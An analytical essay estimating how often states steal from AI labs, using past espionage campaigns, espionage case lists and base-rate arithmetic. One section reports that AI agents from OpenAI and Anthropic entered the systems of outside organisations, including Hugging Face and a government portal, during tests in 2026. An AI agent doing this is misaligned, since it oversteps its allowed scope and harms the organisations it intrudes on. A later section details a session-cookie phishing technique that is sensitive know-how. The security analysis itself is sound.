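A few incidents at the labs themselves had shorter lags. The public learned of Linwei Ding's theft from Google 22 months after his first upload, when prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and of the break-in at OpenAI's staff forum after about a year and a half. The microphone in OpenAI's conference room led to an arrest in under two weeks. None of these is a confirmed state breach, but they involve the companies in question, and they suggest that a lab can act reasonably quickly once something physical or an odd upload exposes an insider. However, they have the same defect as F5. Most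 of the leading labs have been prominent for only a few years, so a case with a lag as long as Volkswagen's couldn't be public yet.

### Intrusions known from the intruder's side

The best way to measure detection would be to get a list of break-ins from the intruders and check which ones the victims noticed. Intelligence services don't publish such lists, but in 2026 AI labs accidentally produced a small one. During tests and training, their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) entered the systems of real organisations. The labs record what their agents do, so they can discover a break-in even if the victim never does.

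OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious activity, flagged the intrusion quickly, and the company told the public on 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, a task it says would usually take days. Afterwards it improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response over that weekend was slower than it wanted.

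Hugging Face correctly concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know whose they were or whether they ran on a commercial model or one that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. So although the intrusion was detected within days and disclosed quickly and voluntarily, the attribution still came from the company whose agents were probably responsible.

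Anthropic, by contrast, discovered only through an audit in July that its models had entered three outside organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Apparently none of the three had traced the activity to Anthropic and complained before then. They may still have noticed that something was wrong and blamed an ordinary criminal, or fixed the vulnerability without investigating who was responsible.

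An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government portal in June. The government heard about it from someone else in September, which suggests that its own staff had not recognised the entry as an intrusion.

The two break-ins that security researchers carried out at the labs belong in the same sample, since those intruders also reported what they had done. Anthropic says it had noticed some of Cathedral's activity on its own, whereas OpenAI learned of its break-in from Hacktron AI.

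Two of these seven organisations, or 29 percent, have said that they noticed something unaided. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 71 percent, even if the cases were independent. They aren't, because three of them come from one company's tests. This calculation also assumes that the other five noticed nothing, though some may have noticed something and not said so.

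The intruders also weren't much like spies. Test agents had no orders to stay hidden for years, and the intrusion that Hugging Face caught was large and fast. About 700 agents took part in it, according to a report by METR, a research group that tests AI models. A careful spy would presumably be harder to notice, so the sample may overstate how often victims detect states. It may also understate it, because most of these intrusions were short, and an agent that enters a portal once leaves less to find than a group that copies files for two years. Leading labs also have more reason and more money to watch their systems than the average victim.

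As far as the public accounts show, none of the seven victims in the sample worked out on its own who the intruder was. OpenAI, Anthropic and the security researchers identified themselves as the intruders.

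## How often states have stolen from other technology sectors

The best guide to how often states break into AI labs is how often they have stolen from chip, aerospace, telephone, software and drug companies, whose technology they also wanted. Most of the evidence concerns China, because US officials and Western security firms have published far more about Chinese theft than about theft by other states. An estimate based on this evidence leaves out much of what other states do.

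### Campaigns with a known number of victims

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate network in which intruders stole intellectual property. Security researchers call the campaign Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed the attack in January and said the intruders had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google traced the attack to China but did not accuse the government, and Helft and Markoff (2010), in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, reported that it was still unclear who was responsible. In March, Google (2010) said the attack had hit more than twenty other American companies. Adobe and a few others disclosed that they had been attacked, but most of the companies never did.

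Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a single hacking group, which Mandiant identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had found the group in the networks of 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006, most often in information technology and aerospace. Of the 141 organisations, 115 were in the United States. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of at least 17 new organisations. Mandiant considered these numbers a lower bound because it could see only a small part of the group's activity. It was also tracking more than 20 such groups with origins in China.

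The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim in ten months, about three times the size of the model file in Miles Brundage's example. The average rate was about a quarter of a megabyte per second, which would have stayed under a limit of one megabyte per second. The case is a precedent for slow theft on that scale, although a lab can watch its weights far more closely than an ordinary company watches its documents.

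The Cloud Hopper hackers broke in through managed service providers, which run other companies' computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that a group called APT10 used these providers to reach clients in at least 12 countries. It also alleges that in an earlier campaign, which began around 2006, the group broke into more than 45 technology companies and US agencies (one passage says this figure covers only companies). At least seven of the victims that lost data worked on aviation, space or satellites. No court has tested these allegations.

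The indictment named none of the companies. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) identified eight providers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Fujitsu, and reported that the campaign had affected five of the world's ten biggest providers. HPE's predecessor found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts dated the infection to January 2010 or earlier. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, suffered five attacks between 2014 and 2017 and worked out during one of them that the hackers were getting in through HPE. Providers withheld information from their clients for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so some victims may still not know they were hacked.

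*Operation Chimera*, by Chen, Lin and Jiang, reports that one group attacked more than seven chip companies around Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park in 2018 and 2019, looking for documents, source code and development tools. The paper examines three of the victims, all world leaders in their parts of the market. The hackers returned to one of them every quarter for over a year to get new data. That company learned of them only because it had connected its network to a business partner's, and the partner noticed odd activity coming from the company's side.

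Chen and colleagues, who worked for the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft, left open whether the hackers were business spies or worked for a state, though the hackers used simplified Chinese and kept regular office hours in a time zone that China shares with Taiwan. EMSNow's *Chinese Hackers Have Pillaged Taiwan’s Semiconductor Industry, Reports WIRED* was bolder and presented practically the whole industry as plundered. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry* covers a later campaign, in which the security firm Proofpoint estimated that hackers had targeted 15 to 20 organisations, but Reuters could not confirm that any of the attacks had worked.

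In April 2021 a company mentioned a possible intrusion while the security firm Cybereason was pitching its services, according to CBS News' *Chinese hackers took trillions in intellectual property from about 30 multinational companies*. Cybereason's investigation uncovered a hacking campaign, Operation CuckooBees, against about 30 manufacturers, energy companies and drug makers in North America, Europe and Asia. The firm blamed a Chinese state group, usually called Winnti or APT41. Cybereason's *Operation CuckooBees* dates the campaign back to at least 2019, and the firm's chief executive told The Record that the victims had been unaware of it. The "trillions" in the CBS headline are his guess at future losses, which is less credible than the victim count because he sells protection against such groups.

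Salt Typhoon, the most recent of the large campaigns, hit telephone and internet companies. The Wall Street Journal reported it in autumn 2024, and the US government blamed China in November. The White House had counted nine American victims by the end of December, and the FBI later reported at least 200. The hackers took records of who had called whom, some officials' private communications, and information about court-ordered wiretaps. Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote in January 2025 that her agency had earlier seen the same hackers in federal networks without connecting them to the wider campaign.

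| Campaign | Active | Victims counted | Victims named in public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 2009 | More than 20 companies besides Google | Google, Adobe and a few others | Google's own detection |
| APT1 | 2006–2013 | 141 organisations | Six American victims, in a 2014 indictment | Mandiant's work for victims |
| Cloud Hopper and earlier APT10 thefts | 2006–2018 | More than 45 technology companies and US agencies, plus service providers and their clients | Eight providers and several clients, by Reuters | Victims' investigations, an FBI tip in 2015, an indictment in 2018 |
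| Chimera | 2018–2019 | At least seven chip companies | None by CyCraft | A victim's business partner |
| CuckooBees | 2019–2022 | About 30 companies | None | A remark at a sales meeting |
| Salt Typhoon | Until at least 2024 | Nine US telecoms companies by December 2024 | AT&T, Verizon and a few others | US agencies and the press |

The fourth column matters most for AI labs. Aurora, APT1, Chimera and CuckooBees had about 200 known victims, of which perhaps a dozen have come forward or been named in an indictment. That is around 6 percent, and it excludes break-ins that investigators hadn't found. If an AI lab had been breached in a campaign like CuckooBees, the published account could have described it only as a North American technology company, and the number of confirmed breaches at AI labs would have stayed at zero. A famous lab would find it harder to stay anonymous than a maker of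 vacuum equipment, so 6 percent is probably too low for OpenAI, but it is far from the near-certain exposure that would make the absence of confirmed breaches conclusive.

### Lists of espionage cases

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes the most widely cited national list. It contains 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. It excludes spying on other countries and on American firms in China, the smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152.

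Of the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the aim, 49 percent directly involved Chinese officials or soldiers, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and 54 percent targeted commercial technology. The list is meant to focus on intelligence officers and their agents, but it also includes people who took paint formulas or sprinkler designs to a Chinese competitor. Its total of 224 cases is therefore much higher than the number of state thefts it contains.

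The entries also count thefts inconsistently. Mandiant's 115 American victims appear as a single case, while a theft of space shuttle data from NASA appears twice, under April 2005 and April 2006, in almost the same words. Some entries rest on accusations that later failed. CSIS states as fact that three men stole memory-chip designs from Micron for China's benefit. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in that case in 2020, but in 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, the state-backed company accused of receiving the designs.

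CSIS expects that its list understates the true number and warns that a rise in cases can reflect more reporting rather than more spying. About 69 percent of the cases date from after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, or roughly 15 a year. In early 2025, a US House committee counted more than 60 cases in the four years from 2021, a similar pace. Other tallies differ because they count different things. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) used 274 documented cases worldwide, and the FBI's director said in 2022 that the bureau opened a new Chinese counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. Most investigations never become public cases, and some find nothing.

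None of these totals gives a rate per company, because none includes the number of companies that could have been targeted. Fifteen cases a year across the American economy could mean that the average firm faces almost no risk while a few firms face constant risk.

### The leading firms, sector by sector

Estimating a theft rate for AI labs requires a fixed set of comparable companies, chosen without looking at which ones had been stolen from. The table includes the five largest sellers in 2018 in each of chips, business software and drugs. For aerospace, it includes the five companies the US Defense Department treats as its prime contractors, and for telecoms, the three national US mobile operators. The period runs from 2000 through 2024.

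The strict count includes a firm if the victim, a government or a court has publicly tied a breach of the firm to a state. The looser count adds breaches that detailed press reports or CSIS attribute to a state, and employee thefts that prosecutors said would benefit a state. Linwei Ding's theft from Google would belong in the looser count.

| Sector | Leading firms | Strict count | Looser count | Basis |
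|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix, Micron, Broadcom | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Micron and Broadcom: insider cases (CSIS; court records) |
| Aerospace | Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Boeing: an employee's conviction; Lockheed Martin: CSIS; Northrop Grumman: Washington Post on Aurora |
| Telecoms | AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Company statements on Salt Typhoon; T-Mobile: Wall Street Journal |
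| Business software | Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Salesforce | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Microsoft's own disclosures; IBM: Stubbs and colleagues |
| Pharmaceuticals | Pfizer, Roche, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson, Merck | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | CSIS names none of the five |
| All | 23 firms | 4 (17%) | 10 (43%) | |

Boeing is the clearest case. Dongfan Chung, an engineer there, stole secrets about the space shuttle and other craft, and prosecutors concluded that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. He was arrested in 2008, 29 years later. The looser count includes Broadcom because of Hao Zhang, who was convicted of economic espionage in 2020 for helping to steal radio filter designs. One of the victims was Avago, which bought Broadcom after the theft and took its name.

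Some entries could reasonably be classified differently. T-Mobile says it stopped the hackers before they reached customer data, and IBM has said it found no evidence that sensitive company data was compromised. The table leaves out firms that installed the poisoned SolarWinds update if there is no sign that hackers used it against them. It also leaves out Merck's losses from NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, because the attack was sabotage and Merck was probably not the intended target.

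Both counts are lower bounds. They leave out breaches that nobody noticed, victims that stayed anonymous, and public cases that a longer search of old newspapers could find. They also count each firm only once, though foreign spies got into Boeing and Microsoft more than once.

Over 25 years, no victim, government or court has publicly tied a breach of one of the five largest chip firms to a state in a way that held up. Yet investigators found one hacking group inside at least seven Taiwanese chip companies in two years. Drug makers have no breaches that meet this standard either, although US officials reported a surge of Chinese hacking against the industry during the pandemic. A sector can therefore have no confirmed state breaches while hackers are copying its files.

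On the looser standard, AI labs have been breached too. Ding's theft would count as a breach of Google, and the poisoned Axios library arguably as a breach of OpenAI. If the leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, that makes two of six within a few years, compared with 10 of 23 firms over 25 years. Two cases are too few to show that labs suffer more breaches than chip makers, and reporters watch the labs more closely.

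### Are AI labs like these companies?

The five sectors are on the list because states are known to have wanted their technology, so they probably suffered more theft than technology companies in general. They are a fair comparison only if states want AI at least as much. Mandiant observed that APT1's targets matched the industries that China had declared strategic, and CSIS lists machine learning among the fields in which APT41 had been gathering data from companies by 2019. AI therefore belongs in the same category as the five sectors, though how much states want it has changed over time.

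There are good reasons to expect a higher rate of state theft at the labs. A state that wanted jet-engine technology could target several manufacturers and hundreds of suppliers, while a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, so the same number of spies would concentrate on fewer targets. The labs' secrets are also unusually compact. Cybereason's chief executive said that rebuilding a missile takes hundreds of separate pieces of stolen information, whereas a model's weights are complete in themselves.

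China's C919 passenger jet shows how little stolen designs can help without the skill to use them. According to CSIS, hackers stole intellectual property from foreign suppliers from 2010 to 2015 to help develop the plane, yet its engines come from a joint venture of General Electric and France's Safran. Thieves try harder when they expect to gain more, which again suggests that labs are more attractive targets than engine makers.

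Other differences point to a lower rate of theft. AI researchers publish a lot, DeepSeek and some other developers release their weights, and distillation gives rivals part of what they want without a break-in. A state can also learn a great deal about building a good model by reading papers and legally hiring a lab's former employees, which it could not do with the design of a stealth aircraft. But the leading labs now publish less about their best models, so a spy would still want the details they withhold.

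A company's size also affects its risk. HPE had hundreds of corporate clients and a huge network, and the hackers used it to get into other companies. A lab with a few thousand employees has fewer entry points to defend and is less useful for reaching other companies. This argument applies mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, because Google and Meta are as large as any company in the table.

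Network intrusions may be the wrong thing to count. Tromblay (2025) considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study for a Washington technology think tank. Security firms get their large victim counts by looking for traces in computer networks, which would have missed someone like Chung, who entered Boeing with a valid badge. If labs lose most of their secrets through insiders, the campaign figures are poor evidence for either a high or a low state threat.

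### The chip industry when it was young

Today's chip makers have been valuable targets for decades, while AI labs are young, so it would be fairer to compare the labs with the chip industry at the same age. Engineers invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, and companies were selling it by the early 1960s. There is no well-known, confirmed case of a state stealing from a leading chip maker in the industry's first ten years, though the Soviet Union was already trying to copy American chips then.

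The public learned how large the Soviet effort had become only because Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that collected foreign technology, passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. Gus Weiss, who dealt with the affair on the White House staff, described the documents in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996). They showed that Soviet collectors had obtained American technology in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors, and at least two-thirds of what they were asked to get. The US government published some of the findings in 1985, when the industry was about 25 years old.

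So ten years into the chip industry, an observer would have seen roughly as little confirmed state theft as observers of AI labs see now, and would have been wrong to conclude that no state was after the industry's secrets. The parallel is limited, because the Soviets got much of the technology by buying equipment through front companies, and so had less need to break into the manufacturers. The 1960s also had no security firms searching networks for intruders, no rules requiring hacked companies to disclose breaches and few reporters interested in microchips. Ten years without a known theft from a chip maker was therefore weaker evidence of a low threat than the same record at an AI lab would be now.

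### A range for the leading labs

We can convert the sector counts into a yearly rate by assuming that every firm faces the same constant risk. If each firm has an average of r publicly known breaches a year, its chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − e^(−25r). Setting that equal to 10/23 gives an r of about 0.023. At that rate, six labs would have 0.14 publicly known breaches a year in total, or one every seven years. The strict count gives one every 22 years.

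Cloud Hopper breached five of the ten biggest service providers between 2010 and 2017. This corresponds to a second starting rate of 0.52 breaches a year across six companies. The next table divides each rate by the share of breaches that become known.

| Starting point | Publicly known breaches a year, six labs | All breaches a year if half become known | All breaches a year if one in ten does |
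|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count, 4 of 23 firms | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Looser count, 10 of 23 firms | 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Cloud Hopper, 5 of 10 providers | 0.52 | 1.0 | 5 |

The lowest and highest estimates are both implausible. The lowest depends on half of all state breaches meeting the strict standard, but in four large campaigns only about 6 percent of the known victims came forward or appeared in an indictment. The highest is based on one of the most successful hacking campaigns ever discovered, against companies that were useful mainly as a way into others, and on the assumption that nine in ten such break-ins are still hidden. A reasonable range for the six labs together is 0.2 to 2 breaches a year, with a middle guess of about 0.6, or three every five years. That range covers any unauthorised access by a state, including through an employee who copies documents or a hacker who reads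 email, and thefts of weights would be a small part of the total.

The estimate of 0.6 is mostly judgement. The counts support only 0.14, and even that depends on choices about what to include. For example, it falls to 0.10 without the telephone companies, whose intruders wanted conversations rather than technology. Going from 0.14 to 0.6 means assuming that about three in four breaches never become known, and that the features of AI labs that make them more attractive to thieves roughly cancel out those that make them less so. Someone could defend an estimate as low as 0.1 by arguing that open research has removed most of the need to steal, or as high as 4 by arguing that the labs are now the top target of every major intelligence service.

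## When states began to want what AI labs hold

The estimate of 0.6 breaches a year is based on a constant risk to the leading labs. The risk has probably grown, because a state has to learn that a lab has something valuable before it tries to steal it. The exposure window, T, starts when states learned this, and the shorter the window, the weaker the absence of confirmed breaches is as evidence of a low threat. People could reasonably choose any start date from 2017 to the spring of 2026.

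### Before ChatGPT

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan for artificial intelligence. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Hackers working for China had already targeted other industries that the government called strategic, so the plan is a reason to expect that Chinese intelligence services started looking for AI technology. CSIS's finding that APT41 was collecting machine-learning data by 2019 fits that expectation.

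But the labs had few secrets in 2017. A month before the plan came out, Google's researchers had described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper. OpenAI was then a small non-profit that published much of its work. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights, and in March 2023 it launched GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training method. The 2017 plan therefore shows that China was interested in AI as a field by then, but a reason to break into a lab came later.

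Some evidence of that stronger interest predates ChatGPT. In *Protecting American Investments in AI*, Drake (2022) wrote in June 2022 that Russia and China were using economic espionage against AI companies. He was arguing for more resources for American counterintelligence, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Linwei Ding's alleged uploads from Google had begun a few days before Drake wrote this. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which made finished models more valuable to anyone who would now struggle to train their own.

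### From ChatGPT to the phishing of OpenAI's staff

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks every government could see what a lab's model could do. State operators began using such models too. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Meta disrupted several operations from Russia, China and other countries in 2024. Opening an account is very different from breaking into a lab, but this use shows that people working for states had found the models useful by then.

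The clearest early attempt to breach a lab itself came in 2024. A group that researchers call SweetSpecter emailed malicious attachments to people working on generative AI in universities, government and private companies, including OpenAI employees, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. The security firm Proofpoint described the campaign that May. OpenAI said in October that the senders had posed as ChatGPT users who needed help, and that its defences had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. The group had also used ChatGPT to research its targets and write code.

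OpenAI called the group "suspected" and "China-based", and a group can work from China without working for the Chinese government. Neither OpenAI nor Proofpoint published proof of who gave the orders. Still, the choice of targets is hard to explain unless the senders wanted something specific to AI, and Proofpoint thought they were probably after non-public information about generative AI. It is fairly safe to say that interest in OpenAI had begun by the spring of 2024. It may have begun earlier, because attempts that nobody noticed in 2023 would be missing from the record for the same reasons that successful breaches are.

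Outside experts at the time placed most of the danger in the future. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official who worked on AI policy, said in March 2024 that he expected the labs' next five years to resemble the chip industry's previous five, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said AI secrets might be even more tempting than chip secrets, because a thief can use stolen code quickly but would still have to manufacture a chip from a stolen design.

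In the same article, John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said that people at some of the smaller companies he had advised had not thought about spying at all. A breach at such a company in 2022 or 2023 might never come out, because nobody was looking for it and the records may be gone.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations he was sure that people were trying to steal the labs' training secrets, and said they might be succeeding. He said some of these secrets were worth $100 million and fitted into a few lines of code. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice* reports that he was arguing for more government help. He had also called for strict controls on chip exports to China. He gave no example of an attempted theft. His remark is good evidence of what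 a lab's management feared in early 2025, but weaker evidence of what spies were doing.

### Models that can hack

In 2026 the leading models became good enough at finding software flaws to interest an intelligence service as tools. Anthropic's September threat report describes a Chinese-speaking group that used ordinary access to Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the group's operators appeared to be undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An intelligence service running a stronger model on its own machines, without Anthropic's safeguards or supervision, could presumably do more.

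In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change hacking and cyber defence within months rather than years. That month, the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). At least one government was therefore treating a model as a strategic good. If American officials thought the models too sensitive to export, foreign intelligence services had good reason to consider them valuable too.

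The best evidence from the Chinese side is an article by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. Chen published it in the journal of China's internet regulator, and Martin (2026) reported on it on 15 September in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen listed six major risks from AI. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, and wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of flaws, link them into attacks and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

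Chen's article shows that the head of a service able to steal from an AI lab knows which models it might want. China also has a defensive reason to want them, since it could use a stolen copy of Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its own power grid before the Americans do.

But Chen was warning about a foreign threat, and security ministers everywhere gain influence and money from such warnings. He also listed political rumours ahead of hacking, and complained about export controls and closed models. None of this shows whether his ministry has tried to steal anything. The article is also weak evidence of when the interest began, because a minister is unlikely to write about a model as soon as his analysts hear of it.

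The plausible starting points give windows of very different lengths:

| Starting point | Date | Window by the end of November 2026 | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI plan | July 2017 | 9.4 years | Official interest in AI as a field |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4 years | General awareness of what labs can build |
| Phishing of OpenAI's staff | Spring 2024 | About 2.5 years | A documented attempt on a lab's employees |
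| Claude Mythos | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | Interest in restricted models with strong hacking ability |

For training methods and internal plans, the most sensible start of the window seems to be the beginning of 2023. By then the labs were famous and had begun to keep secrets, and the intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum shows that someone outside was interested in what they held. The weights of restricted models need a separate, much shorter window. A state that stole GPT-4 in 2023 would have gained a chatbot that anyone could soon rent, while a state that stole Mythos would gain a hacking tool it can't get any other way.

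Almost all of these dates concern China. Russia, North Korea, Israel or Saudi Arabia may have become interested earlier or later, and very little is public about when.

### Emails in an Anthropic employee's name

Several cases from 2026 are more direct signs of targeting, though each is one step removed from a lab's secrets. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how a group the firm calls TA419 impersonated economists and AI specialists to steal passwords. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. From 8 July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

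Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) explains how the July attack worked. The first email was harmless and invited the target to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake file-sharing page. Clicking a document there opened what looked like a browser window with a Microsoft login. The page passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft, so the one-time code from the victim's phone worked too. The attackers then aimed to enter the account by keeping the session cookie, a small piece of data that shows a user has already logged in.

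Proofpoint attributed the group to China based on its malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence's known interests, according to KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story. Because the targets helped Proofpoint identify the group as Chinese, the group's activity is not independent evidence that China is interested in such targets. China has long denied hacking of this kind, and no government had publicly endorsed the attribution when Proofpoint's report came out.

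There is strong evidence that the emails were sent. Alex Engler, a former White House official, told Reuters that he had received one and found it "slightly, nebulously off", and Parker confirmed that two people had received messages in her name. Proofpoint's view of who sent them is more open to doubt, since the company sells email protection.

The campaign is weak evidence of interest in the labs' technology. It targeted fewer than ten people, whom Proofpoint described as experts on regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The firm concluded that the group's aim was to understand American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", and that this extended an older interest in defence and foreign policy. ITPro dates the group's phishing back to at least April 2025, ten months before the email about Claude, which used Anthropic's name as bait.

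### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is more reliable than an interview with its chief executive, because companies are legally liable for what they write in a prospectus. The company wrote of applicants with false identities that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted", as Constantin quotes it. "Have been" refers to past incidents, and shareholders could sue the company if it had invented them. The sentence doesn't attribute the applications to any government. Some may have come from North Korean IT workers, who, if hired, would give a state a foothold in the lab even if their main aim was to earn wages.

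By contrast, Anthropic's warning is that state-backed actors and competitors *could* pressure employees after they join. Lawyers add such warnings to protect the company if something goes wrong later. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the prospectus has more than 90 pages of risks, including the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. A risk on such a list may be remote, and its inclusion is not evidence that a state has already pressured anyone.

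The prospectus does name a past incident involving a state, in which the Chinese group used Claude in September 2025 to attack other organisations. The group misused the product, but no one has reported that it took anything from Anthropic.

### A Russian recruit outside a software company

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged a Russian citizen, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow against a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. No court has tested the allegations. The court papers do not name the company, but a person familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it was Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* also identified the company as Palantir, based on details in the charges.

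According to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026), handlers recruited D'iu through Telegram and sent him profiles of employees that listed their home addresses, relatives and supposed weaknesses. He allegedly photographed laptop screens in cafés near the office and carried a computer and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from nearby employees. They also told him to pose as a food courier and check who lived at certain addresses. He received three payments of $15,000.

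The official attribution is stronger here than in any of the AI labs' own cases. The FBI's assistant director for counterintelligence said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded D'iu, and the top federal prosecutor in San Francisco called it a "state-sponsored operation". But the motive had little to do with AI models, as prosecutors say the handlers chose the company because it was helping Ukraine. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent* reports that a source told Reuters the attempted breach had failed, but the court filings do not make clear whether D'iu's equipment collected any data.

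The case is evidence of a method that could also be used against AI labs. A state was apparently willing to send a paid recruit to California to sit near a technology company's staff in a café, and AI lab staff use cafés too. The case also supports the selection argument, because the operation might still be undetected if D'iu had stayed in the café. Instead, on 3 September, he allegedly followed an employee for nearly 30 miles and ran a red light while she tried to lose him, until she called the police.

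### The labs hire spy catchers

Hiring costs companies money, so it is a better guide to what they believe than the warnings they issue. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that counterintelligence jobs are new at the leading AI companies, according to Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks recruitment, and that openly labelled posts have appeared only in the last couple of years. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026) cites Revelio data showing that Anthropic made 9 such hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November.

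The senior appointments follow the same timeline. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. In the same month, Anthropic set up an advisory council that includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic had announced in the spring of 2025 that it would search its offices for listening devices and introduce clearance levels for staff, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The arrest at OpenAI over a hidden microphone came about a year and a half later. At Meta, the group working on the most advanced models sits in a building that other employees cannot enter, and senior vice-presidents need permission to visit, Constantin reports.

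All this shows that the labs took foreign spies more seriously from 2024 on, and much more seriously in 2026. It is less clear that the spies became more active. Anthropic's workforce grew quickly over the same period, so some of the rise from 9 hires to 33 would have happened anyway. A security team also deals with leakers, criminals and violent strangers. One Anthropic job advert quoted by The American Prospect lists "nation-state targeting of the AI sector" alongside terrorism, crime and activism. Another calls the company "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state and criminal hackers, though that wording may also be meant to attract applicants.

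Warnings about hackers can also make a company look good to customers. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* points out that Chinese hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model made Anthropic look like the leader. This is a reason to rely more on Anthropic's spending and sworn statements than on how it describes the threat.

### What a late start does to the argument

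If states became seriously interested in AI labs only recently, the earlier years without a confirmed breach are nearly worthless as evidence about the threat today. A bank that kept no cash until last month can't cite ten years without a robbery as proof that its vault works. Someone who says that OpenAI has had no confirmed state breach since it was founded in 2015 is counting about seven years when few spies had a reason to target it.

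A rising rate has the same effect even within a fixed window. Suppose that states now breach the leading labs 0.8 times a year, and that half of all breaches eventually become public, after three years on average. If states had breached labs at that rate since the start of 2023, the probability of no public breach by the end of 2026 would be 49 percent. If the rate was instead 0.1 in 2023 and doubled every year to reach 0.8 in 2026, the probability is 80 percent, because more than half of the expected breaches would have happened in 2026. Someone who had given equal odds to this threat and to no breaches at all should lower the probability of the threat from 50 percent to 33 percent in the steady case, but only to 44 percent in the rising one.

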